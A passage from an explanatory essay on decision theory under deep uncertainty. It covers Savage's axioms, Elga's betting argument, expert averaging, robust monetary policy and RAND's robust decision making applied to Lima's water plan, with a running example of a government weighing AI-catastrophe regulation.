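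Leonard Savage gave this view its foundations in 1954 by deriving expected utility and subjective probability together (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013). He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. The proof does not assume that people have probabilities in their heads.

The ordering axiom requires a person to rank every pair of options without going in circles, regardless of what else is available. The sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's respondents violated, requires the person to compare two options by ignoring circumstances in which they give the same result. A third axiom requires that the person's preference between betting on two events not depend on the size of the prize. A fourth requires the person to rank outcomes the same way in every state of the world, and the other three are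 mostly technical.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Maximality, E-admissibility | Ordering, because some options remain unranked |
| Minimax regret | Ordering, because the ranking depends on the other options |
| Worst-case rule | Sure-thing principle |
| Smooth model with a curved φ | Sure-thing principle, and sometimes the axiom about prizes |
| Buchak's risk avoidance | Sure-thing principle, even though it uses one probability |

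Someone who finds Ellsberg's choices sensible can dismiss this table, since breaking an axiom does not necessarily harm anyone. Critics of these rules have therefore looked for cases where breaking one causes harm.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, offers a person two bets on the same claim, one immediately after the other.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Worth accepting alone if the probability is |
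|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 60% |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 40% |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | anything |

The person cares only about money, knows in advance that both bets are coming, and learns nothing between them. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one bet, because every probability is below 60%, above 40%, or both.

Now suppose the evidence is too thin to support a single probability. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and the claim is that the next object will be toothpaste. Someone might say only that the probability is between 10% and 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits the person to refuse A and, a moment later, to refuse B, even though accepting both would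 guarantee a $5 gain.

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted this result, arguing that a person need not use the same probability in both decisions. His position is consistent, but it implies that a choice can be rational even when another was sure to pay more.

A stricter reply is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%, which leads the person to accept both bets. But the person must also value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence does not determine a probability, it can hardly determine a price to the penny. Minimax regret also leads the person to accept both bets and collect the money. Refusing Bet A risks a regret of $12.50, while accepting it risks only $5. Refusing Bet B risks $10, while accepting it risks $7.50. But for a single bet of this kind, minimax regret always agrees with the midpoint rule, so it runs into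 the same objection.

Others let the first choice constrain the next. Refusing Bet A might narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, which would make Bet B attractive. Elga answers that if choices changed beliefs in this way, putting on a rain poncho would have to make people more confident of rain. Or the person might keep the wide range but resolve to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga compares this person with someone who is offered only Bet B. Both face the same payoffs with the same beliefs and care only about money, so Elga sees no reason why one may refuse Bet B and the other may not. Elga considers a rule against breaking plans, with no further justification, no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. This objection is less convincing for governments than for gamblers, because firms and other countries act on a government's plans and lose out when it drops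 them.

Elga originally thought the bets were also a problem for the worst-case rule, but withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A worst-case chooser who looks ahead will see that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B as too risky. If they accept Bet A, they will accept Bet B too, because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5 gain. They therefore accept both. But the rule does sometimes require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

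Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga never established the principle behind the argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The bets show that applying maximality one step at a time is unsafe, but not that every use of a set of probabilities is irrational.

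### A plan that falls apart on schedule

Decision makers are dynamically inconsistent if they choose a plan today and abandon it later even though nothing unexpected has happened. One example is the worst-case chooser who switched from bet IV to bet III on learning that the ball was not yellow. Bastianello and colleagues turn those bets into a choice of climate policy. In their example, experts agree that climate sensitivity has a 1/3 chance of being low. The chance that it is medium could be anything from zero to 2/3, and the remainder is the chance that it is high. The government chooses between two policies, F and G. It will soon learn whether climate sensitivity is high, and can then revise its choice.

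- Today the government plans to adopt F or G.
  - If sensitivity is high, both policies gain 10 units.
  - If sensitivity is not high, the government makes its final choice.
    - F gains 10 if sensitivity is low and nothing if it is medium.
    - G gains nothing if sensitivity is low and 10 if it is medium.

Under the worst-case rule, the government plans to adopt G, whose lowest expected gain is 6.7 units against 3.3 for F. Once it learns that sensitivity is not high, G's lowest expected gain falls to zero while F's stays at 3.3, so it switches to F. A government with a single probability would never make this switch. It would favour G both before and after the news if it thought medium sensitivity more likely than low, and F if it thought low more likely.

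Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* how such reversals can cost money. Suppose the government could adopt F immediately, or pay 0.1 units to keep the choice open. If it doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, it will pay because it intends to adopt G, and then adopt F. The government ends up 0.1 units worse off than if it had adopted F at the start, whatever happens to the climate.

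The government could instead commit to its plan, but then money already spent can affect later choices. Suppose that neither policy gains anything if sensitivity is high, and that the government can buy insurance that pays 10 units in that case. If the insurance costs 3 units, the best plan under the worst-case rule is to buy it and adopt G, with a lowest expected gain of 3.7. If it costs 4, the best plan is not to buy it and to adopt F. Now the government learns that sensitivity is not high. The insurance is worthless, and the choice between F and G is the same whether or not the government bought it. Yet a government that keeps to its plan will adopt G if it bought the insurance and F if it did not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that economics teachers tell undergraduates to ignore sunk costs like this.

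They conclude that Ellsberg's respondents made a mistake. Distrusting unknown odds is useful when an opponent can rig them, and people carry the habit over to urns that nobody has rigged. On this explanation, a government that suspects an adviser of slanting an estimate would still have reason to be cautious.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret out of their critique, but the rule is open to the same objection. Halpern and Leung cite a 1993 proof by Epstein and Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, a decision maker must maximise expected utility to avoid such reversals.

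Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that these oddities are the two sides of a trade-off. People would like to hold any attitude to ambiguity, to ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, and to carry out their plans. Without the sure-thing principle, they can have any two of these but not all three. Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to end up with an option that is worse in every case, but argues that someone who foresees the reversal can avoid this. Which of the three to give up is then a matter of taste. For example, someone may reasonably refuse information in order to commit to a plan.

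There are two other replies. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, argues that many of the criticisms do not apply to quite a few newer models. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes that ambiguity aversion fails to make Ellsberg's choices rational, and proposes that people aim for robust choices, which may legitimately depend on context.

Siniscalchi's answer works well for individuals, who have to live only with their own compromises. It is harder for a government, which often cannot bind its successors and would have to explain to the public why it had dropped a plan after news it had always expected.

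Bastianello and colleagues propose enlarging the set of experts until the reversals stop, but this can also overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose a third policy gains 10 units only if sensitivity is low. Every expert gives it a 1/3 chance of success and gives G a 2/3 chance. The enlarged set includes a distribution under which low sensitivity is certain and G gains nothing, while the third policy has at least a 1/9 chance under every distribution in the set. The worst-case rule therefore picks the third policy, although everyone on the original panel favours G. Averaging cannot overrule a unanimous panel as long as everyone values the outcomes alike, because if every expert expects G to do better, any weighted average of their probabilities also gives G the higher expected value.

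### One expert and a very large loss

Averaging can also let a single expert decide the policy when the stakes are huge. Suppose 99 experts say there is no chance of an AI catastrophe and one says 2%. A minister who counts all future generations puts the loss at a million units instead of 1,000. The average probability is only 0.02%, but the expected losses are 200 for no new rules, 110 for safeguards and 80 for the moratorium, the same as on Expert C's figures with the smaller loss. The government therefore imposes the moratorium because of one expert's estimate, which the other 99 cannot offset because none of them can give a probability below zero. Philosophers call a willingness to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine decisions "fanaticism".

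This doesn't favour the worst-case rule, which would give the lone expert's 2% full weight instead of a hundredth. It isn't quite an objection to Savage either, because his axioms imply a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. But they don't fix the limit, and if it is high, the lone expert's estimate would still determine the decision.

Another remedy is to average the experts' odds instead of their probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Multiplying the three experts' odds and taking the cube root gives combined odds equivalent to a probability of 2.3%, which still narrowly favours safeguards. This method reduces Expert C's influence and increases Expert A's. If A's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the combined probability would fall to 1.1% and the government would add no rules, whereas the ordinary mean would hardly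 move. If any expert said zero, the combined probability would be zero. Someone who advises a government to "just average" still has to say which average to use, and why extreme optimists or extreme pessimists should get more weight.

### When beliefs and values both differ

The three experts disagree only about a probability. If ministers also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, averaging can produce a decision that none of them wants.

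Suppose one minister puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the loss at 20,000 units, while another puts them at 20% and 200 units. A moratorium prevents 90% of the expected loss, which is worth 18 units to the first minister and 36 to the second. It costs 60 units, so both prefer no new rules to a moratorium. If the government averages their probabilities and their loss figures separately, it gets a probability of about 10% and a loss of 10,100 units. The moratorium then appears to be worth about 914 units.

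Using a better method of averaging does not remove the problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if a group combines its members' beliefs and values separately and then maximises expected value, it will sometimes go against a preference that all its members share, unless one member dictates the result. Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 for groups whose members all satisfy Savage's axioms.

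Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler argued in 2004 that a unanimous preference should not always be followed. They imagine two men who both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10 units to each man, losing −50 and not fighting zero. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects to gain 4 units. But they cannot both be right, and the two together lose 40 units whoever wins. Their agreement is spurious because it rests on contradictory beliefs, and a third party who cares about both of them should stop the duel.

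Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require a group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. This weaker condition avoids the impossibility. The group's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted combination of their values, which is roughly what supporters of averaging wanted.

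The duel is a good argument for overruling people who agree only because one of them has the facts wrong. It is less clear that the government should overrule its two ministers, because the figure of 914 units combines one minister's high probability with the other's high loss, and neither minister accepts both. The government could instead average the ministers' overall assessments. This would value the moratorium at 27 units and reject it, as both ministers wish, but the same method would approve the duel.

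### Weights that the axioms do not supply

Savage's theorem shows that a consistent person acts on some probability, but not which one. Suppose one government gives Expert A 98% of the weight and another gives Expert C 98%, each splitting the rest evenly among the other experts. Both can satisfy every axiom, yet the first would add no rules and the second would impose a moratorium. Defenders of expected value have established that any other rule leaves some options unranked, leads people to abandon plans, or lets sunk costs influence later choices. Their opponents have shown that a careful person can knowingly accept these drawbacks, and that averaging requires contestable decisions about weights, extreme estimates and whose agreement counts.

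For the government in the example, the weights matter less than this suggests. If A and B are weighted equally, averaging favours the moratorium only when C's weight is above 57%. A minister who chooses safeguards therefore has to prove only that C is not much more likely to be right than wrong, rather than that C deserves exactly one third.

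## How central banks act on rival models of the economy

A central bank's models may disagree about how far to move its interest rate. Suppose inflation is one percentage point above target. In one model, each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.25 points, so the bank should raise the rate by 4 points. In another, each point lowers inflation by 0.75 points, so the bank needs to raise the rate by only about 1.3 points. Unlike a government facing a possible AI catastrophe, the bank makes this kind of decision several times a year and sees the results, so it can check its models against data.

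### Brainard's case for smaller moves

An obvious compromise is to average the two effects, which gives 0.5, and raise the rate by 2 points. The economist William Brainard showed that the bank should do less than this. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy will work. Let y be the excess inflation, x the rise in the interest rate and a the effect of each point, with average ā and variance σ². If the bank wants the smallest expected squared miss, (y − ax)², its best move, in the form given by Christopher Sims in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, is

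x = āy / (ā² + σ²)

With the two models equally likely, ā is 0.5 and σ² is 0.0625, so the bank should raise the rate by 1.6 points. A larger rise would bring the average outcome closer to the target, but it would also widen the gap between the two models' predicted outcomes.

Central bankers have turned this into a rule of thumb. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports the approach described by Alan Blinder, a former Federal Reserve vice chair: work out the right policy as if there were no uncertainty, "and then do less". The Banque de France quotes a similar remark by Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, about starting with a smaller dose when a medicine's strength is unknown.

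The advice can reverse when the bank is unsure about something other than the strength of its policy. Suppose any inflation left over this year is equally likely to persist in full next year or to shrink by half. If the bank assumed that three quarters of it would persist, which is the average, it would calculate next year's squared miss as 0.5625 times this year's. The expected squared miss is larger, at 0.625 times this year's, so the bank should remove more inflation now than it would if it relied on the average.

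A larger move can also be right when the problem is bigger in the model where the remedy is stronger. If excess inflation is 0.2 points in the model where interest rates have a weak effect and 1.8 points in the model where they have a strong one, the best rise in rates is 2.24 points, although averaging the two models still gives 2. Caution can even add to inflation, because firms that expect a weak response to inflation have more reason to raise their prices.

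### An imagined opponent

Brainard's policymaker knows how likely each effect is. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent dropped that assumption by borrowing from robust control, a branch of engineering that looks for controls that keep a system stable even if the model of it is somewhat wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe the problem as a game:

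1. The bank adopts a reference model, its best description of the economy, which gives each possibility i a probability pᵢ.
2. An imagined opponent replaces these with distorted probabilities qᵢ, chosen to make the bank's policy do badly.
3. The opponent pays a penalty, θ multiplied by the relative entropy of the distortion, which measures how far q departs from p.
4. The bank chooses the policy with the lowest loss once the opponent has made its best move.

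If Lᵢ is the policy's loss under possibility i, its robust loss is

max over q of [Σ qᵢLᵢ − θ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)]

The opponent does best by multiplying each pᵢ by exp(Lᵢ/θ) and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. A smaller θ again means more caution, because it reduces the opponent's penalty for distorting the probabilities.

For the three AI experts, equal weights can serve as the reference model. With θ = 50, the multipliers for safeguards are 1.23 for Expert A, 2.01 for B and 9.03 for C, so the opponent raises C's weight from 33% to 74% and cuts B's to 16% and A's to 10%. The expected loss is then 87.7 units, and subtracting the penalty of 17.3 leaves a score of 70.4. The smooth ambiguity model gives the same score, but here θ represents distrust of the reference model. If the policy were no new rules, the opponent would raise C's weight to 94%. Under the moratorium it would raise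 C's weight only to 41%, because the moratorium's loss depends little on which expert is right.

The bank could also rule out distortions above a fixed amount of entropy instead of penalizing them. It would then be using Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, with the set of all models within that distance of the reference model.

In a standard problem with a linear model and squared losses, a bank that trusts its model can first work out the best policy as if it knew the future and then insert its forecasts. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that a bank that fears its model is wrong can keep the first step and change only the forecasts. Such a policy need not be drastic. Rustem, Wieland and Zakovic (2005), in *Stochastic Optimization and Worst-Case Analysis in Monetary Policy Design*, found that worst-case rules for the euro area tended to be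 cautious, much as Brainard recommended.

### Setting θ by asking what the data could detect

The bank still has to choose θ, and one method is to ask how easily a statistician could detect the opponent's distortion of the reference model. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses the statistical theory of detection for this purpose. The statistician has a record of a given length and must decide whether the reference model or the distorted one produced it. The detection-error probability is the average of the chance of choosing the distorted model when the reference model is true and the chance of the opposite mistake. It is 50% if the statistician cannot tell the models apart from the record, and close to zero if the distortion is easy to detect. The bank picks an acceptable figure, perhaps 10% or 20%, and uses the θ that produces it.

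In an invented example, inflation surprises average zero in the reference model, with a standard deviation of one point, and each point raises the bank's loss by 10 units. The opponent does best by shifting the average surprise by 10/θ points. The table is calculated for 100 quarters of data.

| θ | Shift in the average surprise | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 points | 31% |
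| 50 | 0.2 points | 16% |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 0.6% |

A bank might reasonably use θ = 50 here. At θ = 20 it would be guarding against an error that 25 years of data would almost certainly have revealed. The method uses evidence to set the level of caution, which a laboratory measure of ambiguity aversion cannot do. But it gives little help with the three AI experts, because their estimates are not based on a comparable record.

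### Rules tuned to the wrong model

A policy that allows for small errors in one model may still fail badly in another. Levin and Williams (2003) tested this in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, using three models of the US economy. In the forward-looking model, people set prices and spend according to what they expect the central bank to do. In the backward-looking model, people extrapolate from the past. The third model mixes the two. Levin and Williams measured a policy's loss by how much inflation, output and interest rates fluctuate.

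For each model, Levin and Williams found the best simple rule for setting the interest rate based on its previous level, inflation and output. They then tried that rule in the other two models. They also looked for the rules with the lowest average loss and the lowest worst-case loss across all three models. The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeded the lowest achievable loss in each model when the bank gave equal weight to inflation and output.

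| Rule designed for | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Equal-weight average | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Worst case | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For comparison, the same measure of loss was about 125% higher in the United States in the 1970s than in the 1990s. The rule for the forward-looking model changes interest rates gradually and persistently, which works when people anticipate the later changes. When people base their expectations only on the past, the same rule produces ever larger swings.

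Averaging did well in all three models. The worst-case rule did poorly in the backward-looking model because it compares total losses. Even the best policy loses 19.5 units in the mixed model, compared with 11.3 in the backward-looking one, so the rule accepted a large avoidable loss in the backward-looking model to save a little in the mixed one. The averaged rule's regret, meaning its loss beyond that of the best policy for each model, is at most 3.0 units, compared with 10.2 for the worst-case rule.

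Levin and Williams compare the search for a robust rule to a committee whose members each believe a different model and settle on a policy that is nobody's ideal but that all can accept. This works only if a policy that isn't ideal for a model still performs acceptably in it. When the bank placed no value on steady output, even the averaged rule had losses 127%, 61% and 38% above the minimum in the three models.

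The European Central Bank began in 1999 with almost no data on the euro area economy it was to manage. Kuester and Wieland (2008), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four models developed there. With a moderate weight on output, a rule designed for the most forward-looking model raised the loss in the most backward-looking one by 324%, which was as harmful as adding about two percentage points to the standard deviation of inflation. Averaging with equal weights kept the excess loss to 22% or less in every model. Compared with averaging, the worst-case rule reduced the largest loss by 7% but raised the average loss by 9%.

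### Letting the data choose the weights

Equal weights don't reflect how well each model fits the evidence. In 2003 William Brock, Steven Durlauf and Kenneth West proposed that central banks use Bayes's theorem to update the weights on their models, then choose the policy with the lowest weighted loss.

Cogley, De Paoli and colleagues (2010), in *A Bayesian Approach to Optimal Monetary Policy with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, applied this method to Britain. They gave four models equal initial probabilities and updated them with data from 1993 to 2006. A large forward-looking model then received 80% of the weight, a smaller one with credit markets 18%, a backward-looking model 2%, and a model of Britain as a small open economy 0.3%.

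These weights are much less objective than they look. The researchers had based their initial assumptions about the backward-looking model on American estimates, in which inflation was very persistent. When they assumed low persistence instead, that model's weight jumped from 2% to 80%, although its estimated behaviour changed little. A model's weight depends on how well it predicted the data before the researchers fitted it, so a poor starting guess sharply lowers its weight. If inflation stayed one point too high, the policy recommended under the original assumptions would eventually raise the interest rate by 39.5 points, though very slowly, compared with 1.5 points under the low-persistence assumption.

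The study also shows that a percentage increase in loss can mislead when the minimum loss is small. The rule designed for the large model produced 334 times the minimum loss in the model with credit markets. That minimum was only 0.035, so the loss came to about 12, roughly twice the loss in the large model under its own best rule. The rules designed for the backward-looking model under either of these assumptions were more dangerous, because they responded so weakly to inflation that in all three forward-looking models they failed to determine what people should expect.

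### The delayed fall of American inflation

Even when the weights come from data, an improbable model that predicts a disaster can dominate the average, as the lone expert did when the stakes were huge. US inflation rose in the 1960s and stayed high until the early 1980s, although by the early 1970s the data had discredited the theory that higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Cogley and Sargent (2004) suggest in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* that a central bank might have waited to lower inflation because it was averaging its models.

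In one simulation, a central bank re-estimated three models every quarter from 1960, updated their weights and chose the policy with the lowest weighted average loss. In the first model, which dominated in the 1960s, higher inflation could lower unemployment permanently. In the second, it could do so only temporarily. In the third, only unexpected inflation affected unemployment, so the bank had nothing to gain from planned inflation and should aim for zero. The third model's weight reached about 50% in 1973 and almost 100% by 1975.

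Yet the simulated bank did not adopt zero inflation. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of the other models predicted that unemployment would spiral upwards under that policy, which made its expected loss infinite. The average loss across the models was then infinite too, however small that model's weight. At the end of 1975, the bank therefore planned to reduce inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years. It moved closer to zero later, when new data made the older models' predictions less alarming.

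This explains how a careful bank could have delayed cutting inflation, but it doesn't show that the Federal Reserve reasoned this way. The inflation rate recommended in the simulation was often higher and more volatile than the actual rate. Other economists think the Federal Reserve delayed because it was slow to notice that the normal rate of unemployment had risen. The feared loss of output also depended on a statistical choice. In the 1975 version of the first model, cutting inflation by one percentage point for two years meant losing 58% of a year's output. When Cogley and Sargent estimated the same relationship to explain unemployment instead of inflation, this loss disappeared.

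One remedy is to drop any model whose probability falls below a threshold. That would have let the simulated bank follow the third model, but the choice of threshold would then have determined the policy.

### Sims's criticism of worst-case methods

Sims accepts worst-case calculations as a way to explore uncertainty but not as a replacement for judging probabilities. He wants policymakers to look at the beliefs that a worst-case choice implies and discard the result if those beliefs make no sense. A minister who uses θ = 50 is judging safeguards as if Expert C had a 74% chance of being right, and should be willing to defend that figure.

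Kuester and Wieland ran this check on their own worst-case rule. The rule matched the policy of someone who put 96% to 100% of the weight on a single model, and they concluded that the criticism applied. By the end of 2005, new data had reduced that model's probability to about 10%, which the worst-case rule could not take into account. They propose a compromise much like Ellsberg's, a mixture of the average loss and the worst loss. With equal initial weights and an even mixture, the worst model in effect gets 62.5% of the weight.

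Sims's other objection is that economists who use these methods examine small errors and take the answers to large questions for granted. In 2001, he complained that researchers studying robust control varied a model's coefficients but ignored the danger that interest rates might reach zero and leave the central bank unable to stop falling prices. The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008.

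The usual defence of robust control is that a bank cannot put believable probabilities on the vast number of ways its model might be wrong. Detection-error probabilities also limit the opponent to distortions that would be hard to detect in the data. This is a fair answer to the complaint about unreasonable beliefs, but not to the objection about neglected dangers. If the reference model gives an event zero probability, any distortion that makes the event possible has infinite entropy, so the opponent can never choose one.

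### What central banks do in practice

Central banks consult several models but usually combine them by judgement. While at the Federal Reserve, Blinder compared policies in multiple models, discarded the outlying results and averaged the rest, which is close to the opposite of a worst-case rule.

Recent official documents rely on scenarios. In the June 2025 update of its strategy, the ECB said its decisions would take account of risks and uncertainty as well as the most likely path of the economy, partly through scenario analysis, but it gave no formula for weighing the scenarios. In its revised policy statement of August 2025, the Federal Reserve promises a "balanced approach" when its goals for employment and inflation conflict, but it sets no θ or model weights either.

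In May 2025 the Bank of England published two scenarios alongside its main forecast. In one, weak demand pulled inflation down, and in the other, pressure on wages and prices lasted longer. Five of its committee's nine members then voted to cut the interest rate by a quarter of a point, two wanted a cut of half a point and two wanted no change.

Majority voting is one decision rule. If the three AI experts voted on the policies two at a time, B and C would choose safeguards over no new rules, and A and B would choose safeguards over the moratorium. Expert C could raise their estimate from 20% to 90% without changing either result. Voting therefore prevents one extreme estimate from deciding the policy, but it gives a well-founded warning from a minority no more weight than a careless one.

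## Building plans that hold up in many futures

A city that builds the wrong reservoir has to live with it for decades, and its experts may disagree about rainfall, population and costs all at once. Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure for such cases. Analysts test a plan in many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and use what they learn to design a better one. RDM is mainly a way to improve the list of options, whereas the worst-case rule and minimax regret rank a fixed list.

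### From prediction to stress testing

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others developed RDM at RAND, an American policy research institute, after an argument about its military simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the course of the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight from an untrustworthy model was worth. Bankes answered in 1993 by distinguishing models that can stand in for reality from exploratory models, which researchers use to work out what would follow from many sets of assumptions.

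In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) recommend robust decision making (RDM) for deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. RDM starts with the options, whereas a conventional analysis first seeks agreement on the probabilities and then ranks the options.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
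|---|---|---|
| 1. Frame the decision | The parties' goals, options and disagreements | A list of options, uncertain factors and measures of success, with a model that connects them |
| 2. Run the plans | Candidate plans and hundreds or thousands of futures | A database of how each plan did in each future |
| 3. Find the failures | The database and a standard that plans should meet | A short description of the conditions in which each plan fails |
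| 4. Show the trade-offs | Those conditions, with each plan's costs and results | Charts of what each plan gains and gives up, and of the beliefs that would justify it |
| 5. Revise the plans | The failures and trade-offs | New plans, and sometimes new futures, for another round of tests |

A "future" is one complete set of values for the uncertain factors, such as a 30% rise in water demand with a 20% fall in river flow. The third step, scenario discovery, usually uses an algorithm. One common type starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims away values that produce few failures, until a compact region remains. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the algorithm finds a region of 180 futures in which demand rises by over 40% and river flow falls by over 10%. If the plan fails in 150 of those, the region contains 75% of all failures, and 83% of the futures in it are failures.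 A narrower region would have a higher share of failures but miss more of the total.

RDM analysts usually call a plan robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures. A common measure is

robustness = number of futures in which the plan meets the standard ÷ number of futures tested

The standard can be absolute, such as a loss of no more than 80 units, or it can limit the plan's regret in each future. Under this measure, unlike minimax regret, one extreme future does not determine the result.

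*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates the method with carbon taxes and clean-technology subsidies. In the original study, analysts generated 1,611 futures by varying 30 uncertain inputs. All the futures reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A tax alone did best if warming caused little damage and new technology spread easily. A tax combined with subsidies did better in most other conditions, and had only a small regret where the tax alone was better. A computer search then found no plausible futures that contradicted this conclusion.

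### Lima's water plan

Lima is a desert city of nearly ten million people. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a master plan to build 12 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, by 2040 for $2.3 billion. It was considering two more for $400 million. The utility had projected demand from recent trends and supply from the past climate. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (2015), Kalra, Groves and colleagues worked with the utility's staff to stress-test all 14 projects.

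The utility chose the standard of meeting at least 90% of demand in at least 90% of months. The existing system only just met it. The analysts combined different levels of demand and river flow into 300 futures for 2040. Yearly demand ranged from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres, compared with 855 million at the time and the utility's projection of 1,125 million. For river flow, they used the range of rainfall changes in climate projections, from a 60% fall to a 90% rise.

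Without new projects, the city failed in every future with demand above about 920 million cubic metres. With all the projects it passed in many more, but it still failed in many futures with high demand or low rivers. The analysts then used an optimiser to search more than 16,000 possible combinations for the best plan at each of three budgets. If every project was feasible, the results were:

| Plan | Cost | Where it meets the standard |
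|---|---|---|
| Six projects | $1.24 billion | Demand near the utility's projection, with river flow as in the past |
| Ten projects | $1.83 billion | Also in a few futures with higher demand or lower flow |
| Twelve projects | $2.48 billion | In no further futures |

The last two projects, a reservoir and a desalination plant, would mainly have served northern Lima, where three cheaper projects already met demand in every future. Another reservoir made matters worse in dry futures, because it stored river water that a treatment plant could have delivered immediately.

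Three projects faced legal or environmental difficulties. The analysis also showed that without them, the city could meet the standard only if demand stayed below the utility's projection. Two of the three accounted for the whole effect, so Kalra and colleagues advised the utility to concentrate on resolving the difficulties with those two.

The utility received approval for its master plan in mid-2015. According to Kalra and colleagues, the analysis showed that the utility could save 25% of the investment, or more than $600 million, and postpone less urgent projects. They say it also drew attention to pricing and water saving, and helped win over regulators and budget officials. The analysts are judging their own work, and nobody can check before 2040 whether the shorter list was enough. But the case for postponing the last two projects doesn't depend on probabilities, because those projects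 made no difference to whether the city met the standard in any of the 300 futures. Like the duplicate paperwork in the AI example, they added cost without reducing the risk.

### Signposts and triggers

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, which signposts to watch, and what level of each signpost will trigger a change. In Lima, the analysts recommended starting with the projects that appeared in every good combination. The utility would then watch demand, river flow and the feasibility of the difficult projects, and build the deferred ones only if changes in these signposts warranted it. The analysts borrowed this step from adaptive pathways, a related method that maps alternative sequences of decisions. Kwakkel and Haasnoot, in *Supporting DMDU*, divide methods for decision making under deep uncertainty into common building blocks so that analysts can design an approach for each problem.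 The World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) later tested the utility's drought plan in a similar way and examined its triggers.

A 2012 study of the Colorado River by the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states simulated such triggers in 23,508 futures. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of two large reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, the manager took the next measure on a prepared list, such as conservation or desalination. In follow-up work, Bloom (2015) found that triggers for earlier action missed the goals in fewer futures but had a wider range of costs.

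In the AI example, the government could begin with safeguards and impose the moratorium only if events supported Expert C. Suppose again that A, B and C put the yearly chance of a serious but limited AI accident at 20%, 40% and 80%, and that the government watches for two years. By then it has spent 2 units on safeguards, so a moratorium brings the total cost to 62. Because of the delay, the moratorium cuts the probability of catastrophe by 85% instead of 90%, so the expected loss is 62 + 150p.

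| Plan | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards throughout | 10.5 | 35 | 110 | 51.8 | 30 |
| Moratorium at once | 60.1 | 65 | 80 | 68.4 | 59.1 |
| Safeguards, then a moratorium if both years bring an accident | 12.6 | 40.5 | 98.5 | **50.5** | **18.5** |
| Safeguards, then a moratorium if either year brings an accident | 29.1 | 57.1 | 92.7 | 59.6 | 28.1 |

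On C's figures, the chance of accidents in both years is 64%, so the expected loss of the third plan is 0.64 × 92 + 0.36 × 110 = 98.5. On A's figures, that chance is only 4%, so the plan's expected loss is only a little higher than that of safeguards alone. The plan has a lower average loss and a smaller largest regret than any of the three original policies. The more sensitive trigger does better if C is right but causes too many false alarms if A or B is. A government that followed the worst-case rule would still impose the moratorium at once, because on C's figures waiting increases the expected loss under either trigger.

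Stress-testing the third plan shows three weaknesses. If C is right about catastrophe but accidents are as rare as A thinks, the trigger will probably never go off, and the largest regret rises to about 29, almost as high as for safeguards alone. The delay could also make the moratorium less effective, and if it prevented less than 76% of the risk, it would not be worth imposing even on C's figures. Finally, the plan depends on a future government acting when the accidents happen, even though A and B will still be advising against a moratorium.

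### Info-gap theory

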